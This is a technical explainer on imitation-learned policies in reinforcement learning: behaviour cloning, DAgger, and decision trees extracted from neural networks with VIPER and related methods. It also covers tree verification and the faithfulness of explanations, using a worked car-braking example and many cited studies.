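# Explaining tree-based and neural imitation policies, and testing whether the explanations are faithful

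## Imitation policies and what an explanation of one claims

An imitation policy is a model that learns a task by copying a demonstrator that already performs it. The demonstrator may be a driver, a physician, or another model, such as a large neural network that learned the task by trial and error. A learning algorithm fits the policy to a recording that pairs each situation the demonstrator met with the action it took. People usually use imitation because, for many tasks, such as robotic grasping, it is simple to show the behaviour but hard to design a reward that produces it (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*).

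The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward. A state is a list of feature values that describes the situation. At each step, the policy maps the state to an action, or to a probability for each action. The environment then moves to a new state, and this repeats until the episode ends. The return is the total reward over the episode. An imitator gets no reward in training, but researchers often use the return afterwards to judge how well it performs.

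The example used throughout is a car following another car. The following car's state has two features: G=1 if the gap is short, and C=1 if the car is closing fast. The demonstrator brakes if G=1 or C=1 and otherwise drives on. The states (G,C) have probability 0.4 for (1,1), 0.4 for (0,0), 0.1 for (1,0) and 0.1 for (0,1). So the demonstrator brakes 60% of the time, and the two features are correlated, with the same value 80% of the time.

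### Why a good copy drifts

The simplest way to train an imitator is behaviour cloning, which treats imitation as supervised learning on recorded pairs of state s and action a. If the policy π, with parameters θ, outputs probabilities, behaviour cloning minimises the average of −log π(a | s; θ) over those pairs. For a policy that outputs a single action, it can instead minimise the number of pairs where that action differs from the recorded one.

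Suppose the recording holds ten independently drawn states. The chance that none of them is (0,1), a long gap that is closing fast, is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. In that case, the rule "brake if the gap is short" fits every recorded pair. On the road, a clone with that rule doesn't brake when a long gap is closing fast, so it reaches the short gap faster than the demonstrator ever did. A real car has to brake harder at that point, but the two binary features don't include the car's speed, and no recorded example covers the situation.

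Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classic bound on how much a clone's errors can add to the total cost of a task. If the clone errs with probability ε on states the demonstrator visits, and the task has T steps that each cost at most 1, the errors add at most T²ε. The bound grows with the square of T because an error can occur at any of the T steps and raise the cost of every later step, and on some problems the extra cost does grow this fast. If each error affected only its own step, errors would add about Tε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, Tε is 0.1 and T²ε is 10.

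Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The algorithm trains a first clone on the demonstrator's recordings and lets it act. The demonstrator gives the right action for each state the clone reached, and the algorithm adds these pairs to the old data and trains a new clone on the whole set. After several rounds it returns the clone that does best on validation. The extra cost is at most about uTε′, where ε′ is the error of the best available policy on the states gathered during training, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. A late brake at a long gap is easy to recover from, so u is small. If one slip means a collision, u can be as large as T, and DAgger loses its advantage. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss and a learner that finds the best policy in its class on the pooled data. Growing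 a tree greedily, one split at a time, guarantees neither, so for trees the bound is a reason to try DAgger rather than a guarantee.

DAgger also needs a demonstrator it can query, which is easy when the demonstrator is a neural network but harder with physicians. In *POETREE*, Pace, Chan and van der Schaar (2022) fitted tree policies to doctors' recorded decisions alone, because experimenting with policies on patients would be unethical and impractical.

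It is now less clear that cloning deserves its bad reputation. Foster and colleagues proved that, with the logarithmic loss above, the loss in return need not grow with the length of the task if the range of the total reward is fixed and the class of policies contains the demonstrator's own. The second condition will rarely hold when a tree with ten leaves imitates a large network. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, showed that when the class is too small, the error of cloning can again grow with the horizon, even if the class contains a good approximation. Experiments are consistent with this. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports that cloning depends strongly on the horizon and DAgger less so, and suggests that a poor fit between class and demonstrator matters more than a shortage of data. Kohler, Delfosse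 and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, trained roughly 40,000 trees, linear policies and small networks to imitate neural experts, and cloning did worse than DAgger on both classic control tasks and simulated robots.

Cloning can also fail in other ways. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the demonstrator sometimes acts at random, the number of recordings needed to match the error-free behaviour can grow exponentially with the horizon. Labels on the learner's own states avoid this. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs stable control systems in which any smooth, deterministic clone that learns from recordings alone can suffer exponentially growing error. That result does not apply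 to the example, where braking is a discrete choice, but it would apply to a policy that sets brake pressure. DAgger does not fully solve the problem for small models either. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) shrank the learner's network relative to the expert's and found that a method based on estimated values, which also queries the expert, beat both cloning and DAgger. Its advantage was largest when the learner was much smaller than the expert.

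The demonstrator and the clone can visit different states, so an explanation that fits the clone's behaviour on the demonstrator's states may fail on the states the clone visits.

### How each model turns a state into an action

A decision tree takes a state from its root to a leaf, which holds an action. Each inner node compares one feature with a threshold and sends the state down one of two branches. An oblique tree instead compares a weighted sum of features with the threshold. In the soft trees of Pace and colleagues, each node sends the state right with probability σ(w·x + b), where x is the input, w and b are learned, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability of a leaf is the product of the branch probabilities along its path, and the most probable leaf supplies the output.

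A tree ensemble runs many trees on the same state, so no single path accounts for the action as it would in a single tree. In a random forest, the trees vote on the action. In a boosted ensemble, each tree adds a number to a score for each action, and the policy picks the action with the highest score.

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) computes a score for each action from all the features at once. With one hidden layer, it computes h = max(0, W₁s + b₁), then the scores z = W₂h + b₂, and takes the action with the largest score. The entries of h are the hidden units, and the function max(0, ·), known as ReLU, sets negative values to zero. With only two actions, the MLP can compute a single score and use its sign to choose between them.

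A single tree, a forest and a neural network can all compute the braking rule. Tree A tests G, brakes if G=1, and otherwise tests C. Tree B tests C first and tests G only if C=0. A forest computes the rule by majority vote if its three trees are one that tests only G, one that tests only C, and Tree A. A network with one hidden unit, h = max(0, 1 − 2G − 2C), computes it by braking whenever the score 0.5 − h is positive.

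| (G,C) | Probability | Tree A tests | Tree B tests | Forest votes to brake | h | Score | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0.4 | G | C | 3 of 3 | 0 | 0.5 | brake |
| (1,0) | 0.1 | G | C, G | 2 of 3 | 0 | 0.5 | brake |
| (0,1) | 0.1 | G, C | C | 2 of 3 | 0 | 0.5 | brake |
| (0,0) | 0.4 | G, C | C, G | 0 of 3 | 1 | −0.5 | drive on |

The network's only hidden unit is active when there is no reason to brake. Nothing in the network corresponds to "short gap" or "closing fast" alone, yet the network takes the same action as the trees in every state.

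With four states, anyone can check this by hand. For larger trees, *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) gives a general method that runs in polynomial time. It takes every pair of paths, one from each tree, that end in different actions, and checks whether any state could follow both. If none could, the trees compute the same function. Tree A's path "G=1, brake" and Tree B's path "C=0, G=0, drive on" require different values of G, so no state can follow both. The same is true of the other three such pairs, so these two trees are equivalent. Equivalent trees are common. In *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) listed all the near-optimal small trees for a dataset on criminal reoffending and found about 12,800 on average, of which only about 2,100 computed different functions.

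### Built-in and post-hoc explanations

If a person can read the policy itself, the explanation is intrinsic. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate computation after training, such as a surrogate tree fitted to a network's actions or a number for each feature. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) counts 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that fit a readable surrogate to an opaque policy. Half of those surrogates are trees.

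Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one action in one state ("it braked here because the gap was short"), and a global explanation concerns the whole policy. A tree supplies both. Kohler and colleagues stress that a person follows a single path to work out one action, so a tree with thousands of leaves may be easy to use for one state but useless as an overview. A compact MLP might even be easier to understand as a whole. Although the trees in a forest are readable individually, in practice users of forests mostly turn to post-hoc methods.

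Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions should use models with built-in explanations, because a post-hoc explanation cannot match its model everywhere; if it did, the model would be unnecessary. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that "inherently interpretable" is itself a claim that needs checking. They cite attention weights in language models, which researchers had taken to be self-explanatory until tests cast doubt on this. The claim is much safer for a small tree, since its text is the whole computation, but a reader can still infer too much from it, as Trees A and B will show.

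### Three claims that one sentence can make

Someone who explains a clone's behavior by saying "the car brakes when it is closing fast" may be claiming that the sentence predicts the clone's actions, that it names what determines them, or that it gives the demonstrator's reasons. Evidence for one of these claims may not establish the others.

A clone that has learned to brake only when G=1 makes no use of C, yet the sentence about closing speed predicts its action correctly in 80% of states, because C usually equals G. With a stronger correlation, the figure could be 99%. Rudin gives the example of a model that uses age and criminal history to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both inputs correlate with race in the data she discusses, so a surrogate that uses race might reproduce the predictions quite well, and a judge who read it would form a false belief about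 what the model computes. An explanation can also list the correct determinants without telling the reader what the car will do, since "The action depends on G and C" is true both of the braking rule and of a rule that brakes only when both are 1.

The claim about the demonstrator is stronger still. A driver may have braked because of brake lights that the recording left out, and a clone of that driver can compute "G or C" perfectly even if those weren't the driver's reasons. (A later section covers the related problem of clones that rely on the wrong feature.) Pace and colleagues make a claim about the demonstrator when they present their trees as a way to understand how physicians decide. On synthetic patients, they could compare the tree with the true policy because they had written it themselves. That policy was to treat anyone who tested positive at any of the last three time steps.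 For the real records, which include 1,625 patients in an Alzheimer's study, they had no such policy to compare with. A good match to the recorded decisions then shows that the tree predicts them, but other evidence is needed to show that it describes how the physicians thought.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what determines the model's output, and plausible to the degree that people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on keeping the two separate. Their worst case is a plausible but unfaithful explanation shown to a judge who believes it reflects the model's reasoning.

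They argue that people's ratings of an explanation therefore cannot measure its faithfulness, because raters who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Better performance by users does not show that an explanation is faithful either. They imagine a text classifier whose explanations highlight random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the classifier when punctuation was highlighted, and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with the output. The same would be true of a dashboard that displayed "short gap" whenever the car's decision was sound.

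Jacovi and Goldberg also want explanations judged by their degree of faithfulness, for particular models or regions of the input, rather than as simply faithful or unfaithful. Any explanation simpler than its model leaves something out, so a critic can always find a counterexample. Judging by degree seems right for a policy. An explanation of the braking clone, for example, might be reliable in (1,1) and (0,0) but poor in the two rare states.

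Trees A and B raise a harder question about what "determines" means. Jacovi and Goldberg find that many tests assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. Under this assumption, a method that explains two such models differently would be unfaithful. Gini importance, a common score, credits each feature with the drop in impurity (how mixed the actions are) at the nodes that test it. The impurity at the root is 1 − 0.6² − 0.4² = 0.48. In Tree A, the test of G removes 0.32 of this and the test of C removes the remaining 0.16, so G receives two thirds of the credit. In Tree B, C receives two thirds, even though the rule and the states are the same.

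Under that assumption the score is unfaithful, and it misleads as an account of the rule, since the rule treats G and C alike. But the order of the tests is a real fact about each tree. McTavish and colleagues point out that it matters when a value is missing. If the gap sensor fails while the car is closing fast, Tree A cannot get past its root, but Tree B still brakes. An engineer planning for that failure needs an explanation of the procedure, while someone who only wants to know when the car will brake needs an explanation of the function.

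## Decision trees as policies, and trees extracted from neural networks

Trees A and B contain two tests each, but most tree policies are larger. What a reader can learn from a tree depends partly on how it was built. A developer can fit a tree directly to recorded decisions, train a soft tree by gradient descent and then harden it, or extract a tree from a neural network that already does the task well.

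### Fitting a tree to recorded decisions

The usual algorithm is CART (Classification and Regression Trees, 1984). Starting at the root, it tries every feature and threshold and keeps the split that most lowers the impurity of the recorded actions, then repeats this for the data on each side. It stops splitting when all the actions at a node are the same or the tree reaches a size limit. A leaf holds the most common action among the pairs that reach it, or the average action if actions are numbers, such as brake pressure.

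On the braking data, splitting first on G or on C lowers the impurity equally. A real recording would rarely contain equal numbers of (1,0) and (0,1) states, and the more common state would determine whether CART grew Tree A or Tree B. The feature at the root can therefore depend on which state happened to be recorded more often, so a reader shouldn't assume the driver checked that feature first.

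CART never revises a split. Suppose the correct rule were to brake when exactly one of the two features is 1, and all four states were equally common. Splitting on either feature leaves both halves as mixed as before, so neither split lowers the impurity, although a correct tree needs both features. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) includes a task of this kind with 200 states. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one scores 1, depth-3 trees from an imitation method built on CART scored 0.34, though a tree of that depth can score 1.

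### Soft trees, and what hardening changes

Slightly changing a threshold in an ordinary tree usually changes no action, so the gradient is usually zero and gradient descent can't improve the threshold. Soft trees, like those Pace and colleagues fitted to doctors' decisions, avoid this problem by using probabilistic branches, which let training adjust every node at once. In a cascading tree, one soft tree computes new features from the inputs and another uses them to make the decision. If all the leaves contribute to the output, no single path explains it. Hardening turns the soft tree into an ordinary one, but can change the policy.

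Suppose a state reaches a "drive on" leaf with probability 0.4 and two "brake" leaves with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25. The soft tree averages over its leaves and gives braking a probability of 0.6, but a hardened tree that follows only the most probable path outputs "drive on".

Hardening may also replace the weighted sum at each node with a test of one feature. For example, a node might send the state to the "brake" side with probability σ(2.2G + 2C − 1), which exceeds one half in exactly the three states where the demonstrator brakes. If hardening keeps only the feature with the larger weight, the node becomes "brake if G=1", the same faulty rule that a recording without (0,1) could produce.

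Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026), in *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, measured how much less closely a soft tree copies a network when it follows only the most probable path. They used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to set the power output of a simulated Belgian offshore wind farm, then trained simpler models to copy it (distillation). A soft tree of depth 3 accounted for 56% of the variance in the network's actions when it averaged over leaves, but only 27% when it used the most probable leaf. An ordinary tree of the same depth accounted for 45%, so it copied the network better than the hardened soft tree did. Vos and Verwer also tried differentiable trees but left them out of their comparison because the trees did no better than a random policy. They tested only one implementation on small problems, so this is weak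 evidence about the method in general.

Hardening a soft model should lose little when the model already puts nearly all its weight on one option. *MoËT* (Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues, 2019) combines several ordinary trees through a gate, which uses weighted sums of the features to set each tree's weight. The hard version uses only the tree with the most weight. Training tends to give one tree nearly all the weight in any state, and on most of the five control tasks tested, the hard version performed about as well as the soft one. On Acrobot, where the policy swings a two-link arm upwards, the soft version did better in both reward and agreement with the network. Anyone who hardens a tree should therefore test the hardened version, since that is the one people will read.

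### Extracting a tree with VIPER

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which many later extraction methods build on or compare themselves with. It is a version of DAgger in which the demonstrator is a neural network, usually called the teacher, and some states count for more than others. To decide which, VIPER uses the teacher's estimates of value. Q(s,a) is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the teacher from then on. V(s) is the return from following the teacher straight away. The algorithm repeats the first four of these steps for a set number of rounds:

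1. Run the current policy for several episodes and record the states it visits. In the first round this is the teacher itself, and afterwards it is the latest tree.
2. Label each recorded state with the teacher's action, and add the pairs to the pool from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training set from the pool, choosing each state with probability proportional to V(s) − min Q(s,a), where the minimum is over actions.
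4. Fit a new tree to this training set with CART.
5. After the last round, keep whichever tree did best in validation.

The weight in step 3 is the loss from the worst mistake in that state. In the braking example, suppose driving on in (1,0) gives a loss of 10, because a short gap leaves no room if the car ahead slows down. Driving on in (0,1) gives a loss of only 0.1, because the gap is long and the car can still brake a moment later. The two states are equally common, so step 3 draws (1,0) a hundred times as often as (0,1).

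If the tree can make only one test, "brake if G=1" is wrong in (0,1), and "brake if C=1" is wrong in (1,0). Each rule is wrong in 10% of states, so ordinary DAgger doesn't favor either. After VIPER's resampling, CART splits on G. It would do so even if (1,0) were fifty times rarer than (0,1), because (1,0) would still be drawn twice as often.

This is clearly the better choice if the tree is going to drive the car, but it has no such advantage as a description of the teacher network. A reader of the tree would conclude that closing speed doesn't affect the network, even though the network brakes whenever a long gap is closing fast.

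Because the weighting uses the worst action, a state with one disastrous option and two good ones gets a heavy weight, and the tree may use nodes to distinguish the two good ones. For teachers without a Q-function, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the teacher's action probabilities instead. With two actions at 99% and 1%, the weight is log 99, or about 4.6, and at 60% and 40% it is about 0.4. The weight then measures how confident the teacher is, which reflects how much the choice of action matters only if the teacher's training linked the two.

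In practice, VIPER needed much smaller trees than DAgger. On the Atari game Pong, with positions and velocities as features instead of screen images, VIPER needed 769 nodes to reach the perfect score of 21, while DAgger needed 7,967. To reach a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. Bastani and colleagues attribute this to VIPER's accuracy in the critical states, and they also prove that a policy with more errors can achieve a higher return than one with fewer. However, VIPER's performance guarantee, like DAgger's, does not cover trees grown by CART.

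### Trees optimised for return

A small tree may be unable to follow the route its teacher takes. Vos and Verwer show this on Frozen Lake, a grid of slippery ice with holes. On the 12-by-12 version, the optimal policy often passes through the right-hand side, and VIPER's tree uses some of its eight leaves to copy the moves made there. But the tree never gets that far, and it has too few leaves left to avoid the holes on the left. It scored 0.19, against 0.68 for the best tree Vos and Verwer found at the same depth. Running the tree in later rounds only partly corrects this, because the training data still includes the teacher's own episodes and the Q-values are calculated as if the teacher takes over after every mistake.

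Their own method, OMDT (Optimal MDP Decision Trees), optimises the tree's expected reward directly instead of imitating another policy. Let x(s,a) be how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later steps counting for less, and let r(s,a) be the expected reward. OMDT maximises the sum of x(s,a)·r(s,a) over all states and actions, subject to two constraints. The policy must leave each state as often as it starts or arrives there, after discounting, and x(s,a) must be zero unless a tree of the chosen size picks a in s. A solver searches over the features, thresholds and leaf actions. If it finishes, it has proved that no better tree of that size exists.

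With two hours per problem and trees of depth 3, OMDT matched or beat VIPER on 11 of 13 small problems, came close to the unrestricted optimum on 8, and proved its tree optimal on 7. On tic-tac-toe, which has 2,424 states, it scored 0.43 to VIPER's 0.80. OMDT also needs a complete list of states and the probability of every transition, which nobody has for road driving. An optimal tree can explain its own actions very well, but it copies no demonstrator, so it is not evidence of how any demonstrator decides.

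### Replacing the network or standing in for it

When an extracted tree replaces the network as the policy, the tree's rules are the decision process. If the network still selects the actions, the tree is only a surrogate, and a path through it may not show how the network reached its action.

The distinction matters most for proofs. Trees are relatively easy to verify because each leaf covers a block of states defined by a few inequalities. A solver can combine these inequalities with the equations of motion and search for any sequence of states that breaks a safety rule. Bastani and colleagues did this for a toy version of Pong, in which one paddle keeps a ball bouncing off the walls. VIPER's tree had 31 nodes and got the maximum score in all 50 test games. The solver still found that the tree could lose when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, because the paddle oscillates and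 can miss it. Adding one test at the top of the tree or slightly lengthening the paddle removed the fault. After either repair, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses from the permitted starting states.

The original network did not lose from the starting state that defeated the tree, so extraction introduced this fault. Bastani and colleagues add that the network may have other faults, which they could not rule out. A tree that replaces a network therefore needs its own tests, however well the network has performed.

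Some of the other proofs cover less than "verified" might suggest. For cart-pole, in which a cart must keep a pole upright, the safety proof covers only the first 10 of 200 time steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics. On Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues computed how much a state's features could change before the policy chose a different action. This took under 3 seconds per state for the tree. Reluplex, a verifier for neural networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the five states and reached the one-hour limit on the fifth. The comparison shows that trees are faster to check, but it used a separate network trained on the tree's seven features rather than the tree's teacher, which reads screen images.

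A proof about an extracted tree does not carry over to the network, because the proof covers every state the tree can reach, and the two can disagree in some states even when their agreement rate is high. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, show how weak the link between such a proof and the network can be. They trained neural policies for small teams of simulated drones that exchange messages while searching for targets on a grid. For each drone in a team of five, they fitted a CART tree to 100,000 recorded state-action pairs, and the trees agreed with the networks in 97.9% of held-out states. Using a model checker, a program that computes the probability of an event in a formal model, they found a 0.3% chance of a collision for the trees, below their limit of 1%.

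Farooq and Iqbal then derive a bound for the networks. If tree and network disagree in a share ε of states and an episode lasts H steps, the network's collision probability can exceed the tree's by up to Hε. With ε = 0.021 and H = 200, this is 4.2, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1, as they acknowledge. To keep the bound on the network's collision probability below 1%, the disagreement rate would have to be at most 0.0035%. Their 20,000 validation states are too few to establish a rate that low, even with perfect agreement.

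Farooq and Iqbal simulated the networks directly for 10,000 episodes and found collisions in 0.2% of them. They describe the differences in safety between trees and networks as within the 95% confidence intervals, but every difference they list is larger than the interval reported beside it. For example, the drones kept a safe distance with probability 97.2% in the tree model and 97.8% in the network simulations, a difference of 0.6 points with an interval of ±0.29 points. The differences favour the networks, so the finding that the networks met the safety limits in simulation still stands. The evidence for that finding is the simulation, and the proof about the trees adds little to it.

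If the trees controlled the drones, the proof would apply to the drones much more directly. It would still depend on approximations, because the checked model adds random errors at the leaves and estimates the other drones' behaviour from simulated flights.

### How large the trees become, and what makes them smaller

At depth 15, each of Farooq and Iqbal's trees has about 1,800 internal nodes. Tracing one action takes at most 15 tests, some of which may be redundant, but reading the policies of all five drones would take about 9,000. Increasing the depth to 20 gives each tree about 4,200 internal nodes and raises agreement only from 97.9% to 98.3%. For audits, Farooq and Iqbal suggest extracting subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to the leaves where collisions are likely. This seems sensible, provided the reader remembers that the rest of the tree also determines the drone's actions.

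Other control tasks need trees of similar size or larger. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree with 9,757 nodes that reached a return of 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, limited their trees to 1,024 leaves and used a much stronger teacher. Their HalfCheetah tree reached 5,023, compared with 8,898 for the teacher, and their tree for Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, reached 1,815, compared with 3,917. On these tasks, trees small enough to consider reading performed much worse than the teacher even before pruning.

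Ringer and Tokic mainly study how far a tree can shrink from there. The simplest method merges two neighbouring leaves that hold the same action, which doesn't change the policy. Their best method counts how often the policy visits each node, removes a batch of the least visited nodes and runs the policy again. If the return has fallen too far, it restores the batch and tries removing half of it.

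On CartPole, this reduced a tree to six leaves without loss of performance. On the continuous version of LunarLander, where the policy lands a spacecraft, the average return fell from 237 with 1,024 leaves to 138 with 116, then rose to 206 with 32. The standard deviations ranged from about 90 to 165, so some of this variation may be noise, and the tree size that scores best will probably score lower when tested again. Ringer and Tokic check the return because a rarely visited node can be crucial. But a branch that handles a once-in-ten-thousand emergency has little effect on the average return, so this check could still allow it to be removed.

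Better features can make a tree smaller without removing anything it needs. An ordinary tree tests one feature at a time, so it can only approximate a slanted boundary in steps. Vasic and colleagues show this on a grid where the correct move depends on which side of the diagonal the agent is on. As the grid grew from 5-by-5 to 10-by-10, VIPER's tree grew from 9 nodes to 21, while MoËT needed only one slanted line and two single-leaf trees at every size. On cart-pole, MoËT reduced the whole policy to one inequality: push right if 2.18 × position + 7.22 × velocity + 20.64 × angle + 25.33 × angular velocity exceeds −1. This agreed with the network in over 99% of states, compared with 97% for a VIPER tree of depth 6. The inequality is short, but it is harder to apply in one's head than a test such as "angle above 2 degrees".

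A developer who knows the physics can supply such a combination in advance. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (Al-Tamari and Kadour, 2026), a student seminar project, added a feature called pole urgency to a tree that balances a pole. This feature is the pole's angle plus a constant times its angular velocity, so one test can detect a pole that is nearly upright but falling fast. Al-Tamari and Kadour also added noise to the teacher's actions while recording, so that the data would include recoveries from near-failure. The resulting tree, limited to depth 7, kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes.

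Farooq and Iqbal's features had a larger measured effect. With only the raw observations, their trees agreed with the networks in 78.2% of states. Adding spatial features, such as the distance to the nearest target, raised agreement to 89.4%. Adding message features then raised it to 94.7%, and task features to 97.9%. However, this moves some of the complexity from the tree into the definitions of its features. One feature comes from a lookup table of the network's attention weights, so a reader who finds it in a path has to interpret the network again, which the tree was meant to avoid. This matters little here because such features account for fewer than 3% of the splits.

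Value-aware distillation tries to make a small model most accurate in the states where accuracy most affects the return. Bruninx and colleagues weighted each training pair by how much more the network's policy earned than a simple price rule that wind farms already use. They used this baseline because every controller loses money in some states, so a low return there doesn't mean the action was poor. VIPER subtracts Q from V for a similar reason, but its weights favour states where the student could do badly, while those of Bruninx and colleagues favour states where the teacher did well.

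Their main student was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up one curve for each chosen feature and one heat map for each chosen pair of features. Weighting reduced its cost modestly, from €0.63 to €0.58 per megawatt for each 15-minute period, and did not change its fit to the network's actions. The cost was €3.22 without any control, €0.75 with a depth-3 tree, and €0.21 with the network. Before applying the weights, they had also removed effects that a market expert could not justify to the grid operator. Removing these effects makes sense for a controller that will replace the network, but it also makes the student a less accurate account of the network, which may well have been using them.

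*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) divides the states into regions instead of growing a tree, and fits a linear formula for the action in each region. The method adds regions where the teacher's value estimate (Q) for the formula's action is lowest. On LunarLander, this took 56 regions on average, compared with 152 with random placement. The returns were 155 and 161 respectively, close to the teacher's 162. On BipedalWalker, a harder walking task, the method's return was 226 with 117 regions, well below the teacher's 313. Because the method ranks states by Q alone, without subtracting the value of the state itself (V), it may add some regions in states that are bad whatever the policy does.

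### Jerky control

A neural network can reduce its push smoothly as a pole comes upright, but a tree with a constant force in each leaf can only switch between those forces. If no leaf holds the force that would keep the pole still, the pole drifts across a threshold, the next leaf pushes it back, and the cycle repeats. Al-Tamari and Kadour observed this in their tree, which kept reversing the direction of its force while the network's force varied smoothly. They note that such chattering causes mechanical wear.

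The return did not reflect the chattering, because the task gives a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up, and the tree and the network both scored 1,000. Al-Tamari and Kadour report an oscillation of about ±0.5 radians but also state that an episode fails beyond ±0.209, so how far the pole swung is unclear. Their work is reasonable evidence that chattering occurs, but not of its size.

Putting a linear formula in each leaf lets the force vary within a region. Bastani and colleagues did this to get a cart-pole controller that brings the system to rest instead of only keeping the pole up. Neither their earlier tree nor its teacher was stable in this sense, although both had perfect scores. They extracted a new tree from a classical controller, with one test and a linear formula in each of its two leaves. Using an approximation of the physics, they proved that this tree brings the system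 to rest from any start within 0.03 of upright and centred. The action can still jump where the two leaves meet, so the proof covers only starting states near the balance point, where a single formula applies.

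## Sufficient conditions and counterfactuals for a single action

Even in a small tree, the path behind an action can be misleading. Tree A tests the gap first, so when a long gap is closing fast, the car brakes by the path "G=0, C=1". But C=1 alone guarantees braking, because the car also brakes when a short gap is closing fast. Someone who takes the path as the reason might conclude that the car braked partly because the gap was long, when a long gap counts against braking.

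### What is enough, and what would have to change

A stricter kind of explanation includes only the features needed to guarantee the action. Let π be the policy and v the current state. A set X of features is sufficient if π(x) = π(v) for every state x that matches v on the features in X. If removing any one feature from X breaks this guarantee, X is a sufficient condition, which many papers call an abductive explanation.

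A contrastive explanation is a set Y of features that can be changed to make the policy act differently. Formally, some state x differs from v only on Y and has π(x) ≠ π(v), and no proper subset of Y has this property. The state x is a counterfactual.

| (G,C) | Action | Sufficient conditions | Changes that alter the action | Path in Tree A | Path in Tree B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | brake | G=1 alone; C=1 alone | G and C together | G=1 | C=1 |
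| (1,0) | brake | G=1 | G | G=1 | C=0, G=1 |
| (0,1) | brake | C=1 | C | G=0, C=1 | C=1 |
| (0,0) | drive on | G=0 with C=0 | G alone; C alone | G=0, C=0 | C=0, G=0 |

In state (1,1), one sufficient condition may not be enough for a reader. Closing fast does guarantee braking, but a passenger told "It braked because it was closing fast" may expect the braking to stop once the car ahead speeds up. The short gap would keep the car braking, so both features must change for the braking to stop. A Shapley value, covered in the next section, would instead divide the credit between the two features.

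*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) relies heavily on the fact that every sufficient condition contains at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. If a condition shared no features with a contrastive explanation, changing that explanation's features could change the action while the condition still held. Because of this overlap, an algorithm can compute all the sufficient conditions from the full set of contrastive explanations.

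Both definitions depend only on states and actions, so in any given state, Trees A and B, the forest and the network all have the same explanations. Gini importance, by contrast, gave the two trees different scores. However, Izza and colleagues mostly compute a variant that uses only features on the path, which at (1,1) gives G=1 for Tree A and C=1 for Tree B. The advantage of this variant is that the explanation holds for every state that follows the path and can use the ranges in the tree's own tests. In one of their examples, a tree for data on reoffending, "aged 25 or under" replaces "aged exactly 25".

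### How much of a path is redundant

A path is redundant if some of its features could take any value without changing the action. To remove these features, Izza and colleagues compare the path with every path that leads to a different action. For each of those paths, the explanation must keep at least one feature on which the two conflict. The algorithm drops one feature at a time and restores it only if dropping it leaves one of those paths with no conflict. For Tree A at (0,1), the only path to a different action is "G=0, C=0, drive on". The two paths conflict only on C, so the algorithm drops G and keeps C.

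The running time is at most proportional to the number of nodes times the number of features. In practice, processing a whole tree took 0.06 seconds on average with one tree-learning tool and 0.29 seconds with another.

The braking rule is the smallest case of their main theoretical result. Suppose a policy brakes if any of m warning features is 1. Whichever feature a tree tests first, a value of 1 determines the action, and a value of 0 leaves the same problem with m − 1 features. Any tree that computes this rule therefore has a path on which m − 1 features are 0 and the last is 1. The last feature alone is sufficient for braking, so the other m − 1 tests on the path are redundant. This redundancy grows without limit as m increases, and no choice of tree avoids it.

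A tree has no redundancy only if every path is a sufficient condition. A tree for the rule "brake when exactly one of the two features is 1" meets this requirement because every path needs both tests. Izza and colleagues argue that such trees are very unlikely in practice, and their measurements support this. They used two tools to train trees on 67 public classification datasets. On average, 32.1% of paths were redundant in trees from Interpretable AI, which is designed to produce readable trees and which they limited to depth 6. The average was 46.9% for ITI, which grew deeper trees.

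Even in four published trees from OSDT and GOSDT, two tools that search for optimal sparse trees, between 55% and 75% of paths contained redundant tests. One OSDT tree classifies tic-tac-toe boards, and one of its paths tests five squares for a cross. Crosses in the top-right and bottom-right corners are enough to determine the answer, so the other three tests are redundant. The tree in the first figure of the book that introduced CART also has redundant tests in two of its four paths.

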